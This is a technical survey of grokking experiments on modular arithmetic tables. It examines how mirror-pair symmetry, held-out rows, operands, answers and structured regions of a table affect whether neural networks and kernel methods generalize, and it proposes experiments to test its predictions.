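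The researchers wanted to know whether held-out accuracy can rise while training loss does not fall. Their criterion requires at least 75% of the rise from 10% to 90% accuracy to happen while training loss is not falling, along with changes in the network's features and a final accuracy of at least 99%. Nine of the ten runs met it. The tenth failed only on final accuracy, getting 1,658 of the 1,675 held-out cells right, one fewer than it needed.

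So this transformer still groks when mirror pairs are kept together. With the number of distinct pairs matched, generalization also began at roughly the same time. The table gives median updates for held-out cells whose mirrors were also held out.

| Accuracy reached | Random split, 33% (1,227 cells) | Mirrors together, 55% (2,046 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 4,300 |
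| 90% | 5,400 | 7,600 |

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the number of distinct pairs appears to determine when the rise starts, but it does not fully determine how long the rise takes. The networks with mirrors together had 819 more training cells but took about 40% longer to reach 90%. Distinct-pair coverage is therefore a good but inexact guide to the amount of data.

An earlier experiment by Salah and Yevick agrees with this but can't show whether the number of cells or the number of distinct pairs matters. Their reduced table has only one order of each pair, so every training cell was also a distinct pair. The peak of 85% at p = 53 came from training on about 715 cells, and changing the activation function or adding a layer gave similar results. With 80% of the reduced table, or about 1,145 cells, the network generalized. It also grokked from half of the full table, or about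 1,400 cells containing about 1,060 distinct pairs. A threshold anywhere between 715 and 1,060 would fit these results, whether measured in cells or pairs.

They also tried leaving out the cells in which the right operand exceeds the left by 1, 2, 5 or 8. In the full table this made no difference to grokking, perhaps because the table still contained the same pairs in the other order. When they also kept only one order of each pair, the network no longer grokked at 50%, and at 80% its accuracy peaked at 98.4%.

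Their network had separate inputs for the left and right operands, and keeping only one order of each pair leaves some operands with very few cells on one side. If the right operand is never smaller than the left, for example, 52 appears on the left only in the cell (52, 52). Part of the accuracy loss could come from these rare operands rather than from the missing mirrors.

### When the symmetry itself stops learning

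Coverage cannot explain the failure in one kind of learner, the Recursive Feature Machine, which Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) study in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*. It is a kernel method, not a neural network. After each fit, it uses the fitted function's gradients to update its measure of similarity, then fits again. On a random 50% split at p = 61, it reaches 100% test accuracy.

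They then trained it on all 3,660 cells off the diagonal, which include both orders of every pair {a, b} with a ≠ b, so coverage is 97%. A reader could fill in the diagonal by elimination, because row a lacks only the answer 2a. Yet the machine got none of the 61 diagonal cells right.

Moving cells from the training set to the held-out set raised accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, a common choice of similarity, removing a single random training cell increased it from 0% to 98%. With another, the quadratic kernel, accuracy rose to 62% after 100 removals and 91% after 200. But in experiments at p = 53, when the researchers removed cells together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs they removed.

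Swapping the operands is one of p symmetries that preserve the answer. For each k modulo p, the cells (a, b) and (b − k, a + k) have the same answer, and k = 0 is the ordinary swap. Each cell is its own partner for exactly one value of k. This explains why the machine got a single held-out cell wrong even though it had trained on every other cell. Whichever cell is held out, the remaining cells are still symmetric under the swap that leaves it in place.

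Tomàs and colleagues found that the machine's learned features encode symmetries of the task. When they started it with features for only some of the symmetries, it generalized only to cells those symmetries could reach from the training cells. Swapping operands never turns an off-diagonal cell into a diagonal one, so a machine that has learned only the swap can't generalize to held-out diagonal cells.

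This result does not hold for Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformer, which reached at least 98.99% accuracy at the same modulus on splits with the same swap symmetry that prevents the kernel machine from generalizing. The two learners differ in several ways, including how they update their features and whether the slots share an embedding. No experiment described here tests a neural network with separate slot weights on a split that keeps each cell and its mirror image on the same side, so the kernel result is still a reason for caution with that architecture.

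### Does a network learn to swap before it learns to add?

A memorizing network gets the extra held-out accuracy of f only if it treats a + b and b + a alike. Networks that add their operand embeddings do this by construction. Others have to learn it, and experiments have given conflicting results about when they do.

In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) measured the share of cells (a, b) for which a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. They call this the abelian test, after the term for a group in which order does not matter. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the table for p = 113. Under standard training, the network did not learn the commutative law until it grokked, although they had expected it to learn the law first because it was the easier part of the task.

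The test needs its own baseline. Tan and Huang applied it to training cells, about 30% of which have their mirror image in the training set too. A network that has memorized the training set gives the same answer to both cells in each of these pairs, so it scores at least 30% without having learned anything about order.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan saw the swap much earlier in training. In their p = 113 runs, when the network first fitted its whole training set, it was right on 28% of the held-out cells with trained mirrors and on 0.06% of the others. At p = 61 with a random 33% split, eight of ten runs had 90% of the cells with trained mirrors right by update 520, and the other two by updates 711 and 1,615. Accuracy on the cells without trained mirrors typically reached 10% only at update 1,800, over a thousand updates after most runs had learned the swap.

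Both teams used a transformer modelled on that of Nanda and colleagues, with one embedding shared between the slots. But their training procedures differed, and the clearest case of early swapping comes from a smaller modulus. Whether held-out accuracy pauses near f or near 1/p therefore needs to be measured for each set-up.

Tan and Huang got a network to generalize sooner by teaching it the commutative law directly, with a penalty for any difference between its scores for a + b and b + a. Adding noise to the embeddings also helped, though less, and the networks trained with noise passed the abelian test soon after fitting the training set.

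In *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, Park, Kim and Kim (2024) instead added the mirror of every training cell to the training batches. The mirrors add no new unordered pairs, so they can help only by teaching the network that order does not matter. They tested five commutative operations at p = 97, each with three training-set sizes, and gave each run 100,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy.

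Adding the mirrors reduced the mean number of steps in six of the 15 comparisons and increased it in three. In two others, only the networks with added mirrors passed, and in the remaining four, neither version passed. For addition, the mean fell from 27,167 steps to 10,171 with 5,000 training cells, but rose from 15,359 to 31,699 with 4,000.

Much of this could be variation between runs. In a different experiment in the same paper, Park and colleagues again trained networks on addition with 5,000 cells and no added mirrors, and the mean was 11,647 steps. Against that baseline, the gain from augmentation almost disappears. For x² + y² + x + y, the two baselines were 3,374 and 755 steps, so the 1,014 steps with added mirrors were fewer than the first but more than the second.

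With 3,000 training cells, or 32% of the table, no network passed on addition or multiplication. Networks trained without added mirrors scored 33.5% and 35.3%, close to the 32% expected from memorizing the training cells and reusing each answer for its mirror image. Those trained with added mirrors scored 53.1% and 54.2%. The paper describes the test as excluding the training cells. If so, these networks had learned more than that swapping the inputs leaves the answer unchanged. But the 3,000 cells and their mirrors together fill about 53% of the table, so if the test included every cell, memorization alone would produce about the same scores.

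Hwang and Park (2026) give symmetry a larger role in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*. They measured how far networks violated the commutative law and the associative law, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). After the networks memorized the training data, the violations shrank as test accuracy rose. Across 20 runs per task, a threshold on the violations separated the runs that solved the task from those that did not, though not perfectly.

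A network that adds correctly must obey both laws, so a correlation like this is hard to avoid. Hwang and Park's stronger evidence is that networks generalized sooner when training encouraged the symmetries. The commutative law cannot be the whole explanation, because by itself it takes a memorizing network only to an accuracy of about f. The associative law does more, because it connects cells with different operands, such as (x + y, z) and (x, y + z).

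### Subtraction, division and permutations

Swapping the operands of a subtraction changes the sign of the answer. Mod 5, 3 − 1 = 2 but 1 − 3 = 3. A network that reuses the memorized answer to a cell's mirror image is therefore wrong except when the operands are equal, and the held-out accuracy expected from memorization alone falls back to about 1/p. Division is similar, because swapping the operands gives the reciprocal. In the division run of Power and colleagues, held-out accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000. With the same 50% split, a network that had memorized its half of an addition table could have had 50% held-out accuracy during that period by reusing mirror-image answers.

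Subtraction does have pairs of cells with equal answers. Hwang and Park write the symmetry as x − (−y) = y − (−x), so cell (a, b) has the same answer as (−b, −a). Mod 5, the partner of 3 − 1 is 4 − 2, and both equal 2. There are as many such pairs as in an addition table, and a random split covers the same share of them. But to use them, a network first has to learn which symbol is the negative of which, and a shared embedding does not provide that. A split meant to repeat the anti-grokking experiment for subtraction would have to keep (a, b) with (−b, −a), not with (b, a).

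Power and colleagues found that commutative operations such as x + y and x² + xy + y² tended to need less data than related ones such as x − y and x² + xy + y² + x. They suspected that this was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer can learn a symmetric function simply by ignoring the positions of its inputs. Park and colleagues' baselines show a similar pattern. With 5,000 training cells, addition and multiplication took 11,647 and 20,367 steps on average, while subtraction and division took 38,879 and 35,543, again with large differences between runs.

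The advantage should depend on how the network receives its operands. If each slot has its own randomly initialized weights, subtraction is addition with the right-hand symbols renamed, since a − b = a + (−b), and the two operations should be equally hard to learn on average under a random split. But a network that uses the same embeddings for both slots and adds them cannot learn subtraction, because 3 − 1 and 1 − 3 give it the same input.

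In the table for combining permutations of five objects, only 840 of the 14,400 cells, or about 6%, have the same answer when the operands are swapped. A network therefore gains almost nothing there by looking up the answer for the swapped pair.

### Scoring the mirror-free cells separately

For a commutative operation, held-out accuracy combines results on cells with trained mirrors and cells without them. If a network gets all the cells with trained mirrors right and a share q of the others, its held-out accuracy is about f + (1 − f)q. With f = 0.5, an accuracy of 75% then means that it gets only half of the cells without trained mirrors right. With f = 0.8, it could reach 90% and still miss half of those cells. Even a pass mark of 98% would allow it to miss one in ten of them at f = 0.8.

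Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore score all held-out cells and the mirror-free ones separately. At p = 61 with a random 33% split, all ten runs met the criterion on the mirror-free cells, but only five met it on all held-out cells. The networks had learned the mirrored cells so early that accuracy on all held-out cells was already 27% to 34% when the relevant period began, which left too little of the rise within that period.

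Separate scoring leaves the split unchanged and only reduces the number of test cells. At p = 113 with 20% of cells in training, more than 8,100 of the 10,216 held-out cells have no mirror image in the training set. A split that keeps each cell on the same side as its mirror image makes this true of every held-out cell, but it needs a larger training fraction for the same coverage. For example, it needs 51% of cells in training to match a random split with 30%.

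Very small tables leave too few cells for either approach. In Ootani's main task, where p = 10 and 80 of the 100 cells are in training, only about five of the 20 held-out cells would be mirror-free. Keeping mirror images on the same side of the split would make all 20 mirror-free, but they would include only about ten distinct sums.

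## Holding out whole rows, operands or answers

A random split leaves training cells in practically every row and column, so it does not test whether a network can handle a symbol it has never seen as a left operand, right operand or answer. With training fraction f, the expected number of left operands without a training cell is about p(1 − f)^p, or 10⁻¹³ at p = 97 and f = 0.3. The same holds for right operands and answers, which also have p cells each. The number is noticeable only for small tables or small fractions: 0.28 at p = 10 with f = 0.3, and 0.67 at p = 97 with f = 0.05.

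Random splits also miss some failures to generalize in ordinary addition. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tested a baseline that only collects the digit-by-digit rules found in its training sums. The baseline got every held-out sum right on a random 80/20 split of two-digit addition, but failed on splits that deliberately held out certain digit pairs or carries.

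Testing how a network handles a missing operand or answer likewise requires holding it out on purpose. No experiment discussed here holds one out of a modular table with one symbol per number, so the predictions below are derivations. Experiments on digit addition and on simpler symbol rules provide indirect evidence for some of them.

### One missing row

If a split holds out row a, which contains every sum with a on the left, the training set still includes sums with a on the right, in column a.

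Whether the training cells determine the held-out row depends on the assumptions. If each operand slot has its own unknowns, left operand a has no connection to the rest of the graph, and p different rows fit. Adding the rule that no answer repeats within a column leaves only one of them, once the other rows are known. This elimination doesn't work for two missing rows, because swapping them gives another valid table. If a symbol instead has the same value in both slots, one training cell in column a can fix the value of a, however many rows are missing.

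With separate one-hot inputs, left-hand a has its own column of weights. No training cell uses that column, so its gradient from the training loss is exactly zero. The column keeps its random starting values unless there is weight decay, which shrinks it by the same factor at every update. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, less than 1/20,000 of it remains after 10,000 updates.

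An explicit solution by Gromov shows why the network then fails on the row. Each hidden neuron adds a wave for the left operand, cos A, to a wave for the right operand, cos B, and squares the total. The square contains the product

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B),

and only the cos(A + B) part depends on the sum a + b. If weight decay has removed the left wave, the product disappears and the output depends on b alone. If the left weights are still random, the product carries no information about the value of a. Accuracy on the row should therefore be near 1/p. It could be lower still, because the correct answer for cell (a, b) never occurs in column b of the training set.

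This argument holds exactly for the smallest-norm networks of Gu and colleagues, which have a separate embedding table for each operand slot. If a left operand is absent from training, its embedding affects no training cell, so minimizing the norm sets it to zero. With k missing rows, the network gives the same answer in all k held-out cells of a column and is right in at most one of them. Gu and colleagues' accuracy guarantee assumes a random training set, so it does not cover this split.

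When both operands share an embedding, examples with a on the right train the same vector that the network uses for a on the left. Suppose the training set at p = 97 contains every cell outside row a. A network that adds its two embeddings, like the multilayer perceptrons in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same output, so it would get 96 of the 97 held-out cells right just by memorizing the training set. A network with separate weights for each slot would get about one right, even if it had learned to add on all the other rows. Accuracy on the held-out row would therefore wrongly suggest that the first network had generalized and that the second had only memorized.

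A transformer with a shared embedding and position vectors lies between these cases, because it has to learn that a symbol means the same thing in both slots. The closest evidence comes from *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), which trained a small language model on three-digit addition with the numbers written as digits. The researchers removed the digit 5 from one position in the training data but kept it in the others, then tested the model on sums with a 5 in that position. The figures in brackets are for a model trained without this exclusion.

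| Position with no 5 in training | Answer written hundreds first | Answer written units first |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 76.7% (87.5%) | 66% (99.9%) |
| Tens | 78.5% (88.7%) | 94.2% (99.95%) |
| Hundreds | 83.5% (91.8%) | 85.5% (100%) |

The model transferred much of what it had learned about the digit 5 to a position where 5 had never appeared in training, but in some cases the transfer was far from complete. A modular network might transfer less, since it has only two slots and no other digits in the same number to help.

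If the network has separate weights for each slot, failure on a missing row is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't learned the rule, because it may know how to combine values but lack a value for left-hand a. With a shared embedding, the network gets that value from column a, so failure shows that it has not learned to treat the slots alike.

To check these predictions, researchers could train both types of network on 30% of the cells in the other rows and score only the cells in row a whose mirror images are also held out. At p = 97, that would be about 68 of the row's 97 cells. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several values of a, because the result for one row could depend on its symbol's starting weights.

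### An operand missing from both slots

Removing an operand from both slots holds out 2p − 1 cells of the table, or 193 at p = 97. A shared embedding no longer helps, because the operand's symbol never appears as an input during training.

In one example, addition mod 5 uses letters for the operands and numbers for the answers, so nothing connects the two sets of symbols. The letters D and E do not appear in training.

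| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | ? |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | ? |
| **C** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | ? |
| **D** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **E** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A solver that knows this is a renamed addition table can work out that A, B and C stand for 0, 1 and 2. D and E must be 3 and 4, but either order fits. A + D is therefore 3 or 4, and more training on A, B and C could not settle which. The cell D + E is an exception, because the answer is 2 in both cases. If only E were missing, it would have to be 4.

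If k operands are absent from training, the k remaining values can be assigned to them in k! ways. Elimination therefore determines the assignment only when k = 1. A solver that picks an assignment at random correctly fills, on average, 1/k of the cells that pair an absent operand with a seen one.

The usual modular table uses the same symbols for operands and answers, which changes what the data determine. If we rename the letters 0 to 4, the operands 3 and 4 are still absent, but both appear as answers. The training cell 1 + 2 = 3 now gives the value of the operand 3. To find 3 + 1, for example, we can replace 3 with 1 + 2 and rearrange:

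3 + 1 = (1 + 2) + 1 = 2 + (1 + 1) = 2 + 2 = 4.

Every step uses a training cell or a law of addition. The order of the two missing operands is now determined, because swapping 3 and 4 would contradict 1 + 2 = 3.

But many networks have no evident way to use this information. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has separate weight matrices for input symbols and for scoring answers. Training on 1 + 2 = 3 adjusts the input weights for 1 and 2 and the output weights for 3, but only weight decay changes the input weights for 3.

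A permutation-equivariance argument bounds a network's accuracy on operands absent from training. If two operands, a and a′, are absent, swapping their random starting input weights leaves training unchanged, because neither symbol occurs as an input. Averaged over starting weights, the network must therefore give each possible answer to a + b as often as it gives that answer to a′ + b. The two correct answers differ, so the success rates on the two cells cannot add up to more than 100%. With k absent operands, average accuracy on cells that pair them with a seen operand is at most 1/k, which is no better than a solver that ignores the shared symbols and guesses the order of the absent operands.

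Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove a related result for fully connected networks with concatenated one-hot inputs. They consider tasks in which the answer depends only on how the symbols in a string relate to each other, such as whether two symbols are the same. On average over its random starting weights, a network trained by stochastic gradient descent or Adam gives the same output for every string made entirely of unseen symbols, however much training data it has. Training does not find suitable weights, although they exist.

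Earlier experiments found this failure on simple rules. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016), networks learned to give high scores to two-letter words with identical letters. With one-hot letters and one hidden layer, the networks scored AA near 1 but YY and ZZ, whose letters had not appeared in training, only about 0.3. More hidden layers did not help. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) found partial success when each letter was encoded as a pattern of features shared with other letters. But *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that activating every input neuron during training isn't enough for a network to learn an identity rule.

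Transformers can do better on some of these tasks because attention lets them compare two symbols directly. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide enough transformer learns to apply rules such as same-or-different to new symbols, given enough varied data. That ability is of little use in an addition table, where the network needs the value of each symbol. One exception is a + 0 = a, which only requires copying, though even copying can be hard for a network to learn. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains that a standard fully connected network does not favor copying over the many other one-to-one mappings from inputs to outputs.

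*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* reports success with held-out operands, but its numbers were written as digits. The researchers excluded 100, 200 or 500 of the possible three-digit numbers from training, and the model that wrote the units digit of its answers first still got nearly all sums with the excluded numbers right. They point out that standard methods for filling in a table from its low-rank structure cannot recover an empty row or column. A model that has never seen 573 has still seen 5, 7 and 3, and the digit-by-digit procedure works for any combination of them, whereas an excluded operand in a modular table with one symbol per number has no familiar parts.

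When two or more operands are absent from training and the operands and answers use separate symbols, the data do not determine the held-out cells, so failure on them is not evidence about whether the network has learned the rule. When operands and answers share symbols, the data do determine those cells, and failure shows that the network has not connected a number's role as an answer with its role as an operand. It could still have learned a rule that works for every operand in the training data. A single absent operand is a poor test in either case, because a solver can identify it by elimination and the 1/k limit does not rule out success.

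A direct experiment would remove two operands from both slots in the training data, then compare networks with separate input and output weights to networks with tied weights, which use the same vector for a symbol as input and output. With separate weights, average accuracy on cells with one absent operand should not exceed 50%, apart from sampling error. This limit does not apply to tied weights, because training on 1 + 2 = 3 also changes the input vector for 3. An average well above 50% with tied weights would show that the network had used the answers to learn about the operands.

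### A missing answer

The cells with answer c form a diagonal stripe through the table, with one cell in each row and column. If a split holds out only this stripe, every row is missing one cell and the answer c, so a reader can fill in each held-out cell with c. If a split holds out two answers, a reader who knows the rule can still sort the held-out cells into two stripes but can't tell which answer belongs to which stripe. As before, using the same symbols for operands and answers removes the ambiguity, because each missing answer still occurs as an operand.

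In the network, the score for answer c is the product of an output vector W_c and the hidden features φ(x) of the input cell x. With softmax and the usual loss, each gradient step changes W_c by

−η [ (1/n) Σ P(c | x) φ(x) + λ W_c ],

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, n the number of training cells and P(c | x) the probability the network assigns to c on cell x. The correct answer is never c, so the first term always works to lower the score of c on the training cells. No training cell raises it. Under the squared-error loss that Gromov uses, the target for c is zero on every training cell, which W_c = 0 satisfies perfectly.

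This would seem to guarantee failure, but lowering c on all the other sums can raise it on its own sum. Suppose the features depend only on the sum s and add up to zero over all p sums, as cosine waves do. Then

−Σ_{s≠c} φ(s) = φ(c),

so equal downward pushes on the other sums move W_c towards φ(c), the direction that makes c the answer to its own cells. In effect, the output layer can fill in one missing answer by elimination. With two missing answers, c and d, both output vectors move towards φ(c) + φ(d), and the two answers tie.

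Real networks meet these conditions only partly. Hidden values that are never negative do not cancel out, and pushing W_c against their common part lowers the score of c on every input. The push also fades as the network becomes confident and P(c | x) approaches zero, while weight decay continues to shrink W_c. Accuracy on a single missing answer could therefore be anywhere from zero to high, and has to be measured by experiment.

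For two or more missing answers, the prediction is firmer. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that the output vectors of labels absent from training move together. Each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²P,

where r is the greatest possible length of the features and P is the highest probability the network gives either absent label on any training example. Once the network fits its training data well, P is close to zero and the distance shrinks steadily. The proof covers gradient descent with weight decay. In experiments with the AdamW optimizer, the researchers saw the same collapse when the last layer normalized its features, even without weight decay.

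They also tested the effect on logic problems, using 100 symbols that never appeared in training. A standard transformer failed when even one symbol in a problem was new. It had learned not to output unseen symbols, and either ignored them or substituted familiar ones. Freezing the symbol vectors at their random starting values, or resetting them every 100 steps, allowed models to generalize to new symbols, though resetting needed sufficiently varied training data or an added copying mechanism. These remedies would probably not help a network output a sum that was missing from training, because it has to compute which symbol to output, whereas a model solving the logic problems can copy the new symbol from the question.

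A network could also compute the missing sum correctly in its hidden layer and lack only the label for it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by freezing the hidden layers, adding a few cells with answer c to the training set, and fitting only W_c. If the network then gets the remaining cells with that answer right, only the label was missing, and the earlier failure is not evidence against the network having learned the rule. If it gets them wrong, the rule it learned does not extend to that sum. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use a similar technique on random splits, fitting a separate output layer to the training cells without changing the network. At p = 31, this layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did.

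### How many cells to restore

A solver that knows the form of the operation can work out a missing row from one restored cell, because that cell reconnects the row's left operand to the rest of the graph. When k rows, operands or answers are missing, k − 1 restored cells can be enough, because the solver can identify the last missing item by elimination.

A network probably needs more than one restored cell to recover a row. The input weights for one symbol may consist of a hundred or more numbers, and many settings of them give the right answer for that cell and wrong answers for the rest of the row. Networks can generalize from a random 20% split at p = 97, which suggests an upper limit of about 19 training cells per row. A network that already adds correctly elsewhere may need fewer than ten to recover much of a row, since the networks of Varma and colleagues kept much of their accuracy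 with only seven to nine training cells per row.

A row with only a few restored cells may also take longer to learn. Suppose the training set contains 30% of the cells in the other 96 rows, or about 2,800 cells. A single restored cell contributes about one part in 2,800 to the average loss, compared with about one part in 96 for a whole ordinary row. Weight decay, however, acts at full strength on the restored operand's weights at every update. With plain gradient descent, the network could fail on the restored row because the operand's weights change too slowly or because weight decay keeps them too small.

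Evidence from other settings supports a delay. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) argues that late updates to the embeddings of infrequent symbols can affect convergence and generalization in modular arithmetic. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), models made poor use of position embeddings that training had rarely updated, which the researchers say longer training can fix. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, an open-weight language model from Google, on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps when they were symbols Google had left unused in training, whose vectors had partly collapsed together.

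An experiment could restore 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cells of a missing row and measure accuracy on the row's other cells, with enough training steps for the slowest case. Running it in two versions would separate the difficulty of learning the missing operand's value from that of extending the network's rule to it. The first version would train the whole network from scratch with the restored cells. The second would start with a network that already adds on the other rows and train only the missing operand's input weights. If a few cells are enough in the second version but not the first, the rule extends to the new operand and the difficulty is in learning its value during ordinary training.

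Existing runs already contain some of this information. In a random 30% split at p = 97, rows average 29 training cells each but typically range from about 18 to 40. Researchers could compare accuracy across these rows while the network is still generalizing, when any disadvantage from having fewer training cells should be easiest to see.

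## Holding out a region while every operand is still seen

A network can fail on a missing row just because it hasn't learned a value for that row's symbol. To test how it combines symbols it has learned, researchers can hold out a region of the table that still leaves some training cells for every operand. Whether the training cells determine the hidden answers then depends on the shape of the region.

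### One hidden rectangle

This table for p = 5 hides the four cells in which both operands are 3 or 4.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? | ? |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |

Every operand still appears in both slots. If each answer has the form x_a + y_b, three visible cells are enough to work out a hidden one:

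3 + 3 = (3 + 0) − (0 + 0) + (0 + 3) = 3 − 0 + 3 = 1.

The same step works for any hidden rectangle with rows A and columns B, as long as at least one row and one column lie outside it, because the training cells still connect all the operands. At p = 97, hiding a block of 48 rows and 48 columns removes 2,304 of the 9,409 cells from training, and every operand keeps at least 49 cells in each slot.

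For addition, the hidden cells should draw their left operands (set A) and right operands (set B) from the same numbers. If the hidden cells have 0 or 1 on the left and 3 or 4 on the right, all their mirror images are in the training set, and a network could score 100% on the hidden cells by memorizing the training cells and ignoring the order of the operands. When A = B, the mirror images are hidden as well.

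### Two visible blocks

The next table shows only the block where both operands are 0, 1 or 2 and the block where both are 3 or 4.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | ? |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | ? |
| **3** | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | ? | ? | 2 | 3 |

Again, every operand appears in both slots, but no training cell pairs an operand from {0, 1, 2} with one from {3, 4}. Adding a shift t to x₃ and x₄ and subtracting it from y₃ and y₄ therefore leaves the training cells unchanged, but it gives 0 + 3 = 3 − t and 3 + 0 = 3 + t, or 2 and 4 when t = 1. The five values of t give five tables that fit the training cells, and each hidden cell takes every value from 0 to 4 once across them. Averaged over these tables, no learner can therefore get more than one in five hidden cells right, although one with a bias towards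 true addition could do well on the table with t = 0.

Two further assumptions would determine the shift. One is that no answer repeats within a row. Row 0 contains 0, 1 and 2, so its hidden cells must hold 3 and 4, which leaves only t = 0. The same argument works for every prime p, because no nonzero shift maps a set containing only some of the answers onto itself.

If each symbol has the same value in both slots, the visible cell 3 + 3 = 1 gives 2x₃ = 1 (mod 5), so x₃ = 3. To leave the shift undetermined for a network with a shared embedding, the training set must instead consist of the blocks with one operand from {0, 1, 2} and the other from {3, 4}. Adding t to the values in one group and subtracting it from those in the other then changes no training answer.

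A network with separate weights for the two slots will probably fail on the two-block split. In Gromov's explicit solution, each hidden neuron combines a wave over the left operands with a wave over the right ones. Suppose we turn the left wave forward by some angle for operands 3 and 4 and turn the right wave back by the same angle. The turns cancel in the visible blocks, and the size of the weights stays essentially the same, so neither the training loss nor weight decay pushes the angle toward zero. In the hidden blocks only one of the turns applies, so the combined wave peaks at the wrong answer. Each neuron can also end up with a different angle, in which case the waves peak at different answers and accuracy should be close to chance. This prediction follows from the algebra of one solution and still needs to be tested by experiment.

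### Blocks without an order

The hidden rectangle above looks like a corner of the table only because we wrote the operands in numerical order, and a network with one-hot inputs doesn't receive that order. Doubling every symbol mod 97 preserves addition, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and turns the operands 0 to 47 into the even numbers from 0 to 94. If all sums of two operands below 48 are hidden, predicting them is therefore exactly as hard for such a network, on average over its starting weights, as predicting all sums of two even operands up to 94 when those are hidden instead.

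Rectangles of the same size can still differ in how many examples of each answer they remove from training. If the held-out block contains every pair with both operands below 48, the answer 47 occurs 48 times in it and loses about half of its 97 training cells, while 95 and 96 lose none. If the 48 operands are chosen at random, each answer loses about 24. The network's input doesn't indicate that a block is contiguous, but holding out such a block leaves fewer training examples of some answers than others.

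A contiguous block is also easier to fill in by elimination. In the table with one hidden rectangle, row 3 lacks 1 and 2 and column 4 lacks 2 and 3, so the cell 3 + 4 must hold 2. The other three cells then follow. The same procedure, starting from a corner and working along each row, completes any block of consecutive operands that covers at most half of them. With 48 randomly selected operands at p = 97, about 24 answers remain possible in a typical hidden cell, so elimination can't start. A researcher who wants to rule out elimination should therefore choose a scattered set.

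The numerical order of the operands matters when the input encoding represents it, as binary and decimal encodings do. Holding out a block of large operands then tests whether the network can extrapolate beyond the numbers it trained on.

### Learners that add one value per operand

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study ordinary addition with a rectangle of the addition table held out. They train on whole rows and columns and test on the rest. They prove that if a kernel method's similarity between two inputs depends only on how many operands the inputs share, its output on an unseen pair is always a sum f(a) + g(b), with one value for each operand.

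Ordinary addition has this form, so these methods can generalize to the hidden rectangle, but their answers are too small. If the training set contains every pair with at least one operand from a group of r, and the values in the group and in the table both average zero, the predictions are the true sums multiplied by

rS / (1 + (r − 2)S).

S measures how strongly the method's representation encodes each operand by itself. It is at most 1/2, and a lower value means the representation also encodes pairs as units, which lets the method memorize. With S = 0.4, the method predicts two-thirds of the true sum when only operand 0 is in the group and 86% of it when three operands are. In the theory, it makes no difference whether the hidden operands lie between the trained ones or beyond them. Lippl and Stachenfeld found similarly compressed answers in deep networks that added pairs of digit images.

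Modular addition is much harder for such a method. A classifier needs a score for each of the p answers, and on an unseen pair each score is again a sum of one value for a and one for b. The correct answer to a hidden cell never appears in the training cells of row a or column b, but most wrong answers do. Both values therefore tend to be lower for the correct answer than for most wrong ones, so accuracy on the rectangle should be below chance. A network can avoid this only by changing its features during training.

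A result on matrix completion shows what kind of features it needs. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, consider a table split into four blocks, with three visible and one hidden, where each entry is a product of a vector for the row and a vector for the column. The hidden block has a unique completion only if the visible block diagonally opposite it has the same rank as the whole table. (The rank is the number of independent patterns from which all the rows can be built.)

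For modular addition, this depends on how we write the answers. If we replace each answer by cos(2π(a + b)/p), the table has rank 2, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

The visible 3-by-3 corner in the small example has rank 2 as well, so the hidden block can be completed in only one way. With one-hot answers, each answer has its own table of zeros and ones. Each table has rank 5, but a 3-by-3 corner can have rank 3 at most, so the condition fails. The same visible cells therefore determine the hidden ones for a learner that uses waves but not for one that treats every answer as a separate pattern.

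### A half-table chosen by squares

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use a structured split with no rectangles. A cell (a, b) goes into the training set if b − a is a nonzero square mod p. At p = 5 the nonzero squares are 1 and 4, so row 0 contributes the cells (0, 1) and (0, 4), and row 1 contributes (1, 2) and (1, 0). Each allowed difference selects one cell from every row, every column and every answer, so every operand appears (p − 1)/2 times in each slot and every answer appears (p − 1)/2 times in total. The split holds out just over half of the table, including the whole diagonal. For any prime p ≥ 5, the training cells connect all the operands, so they determine the hidden cells.

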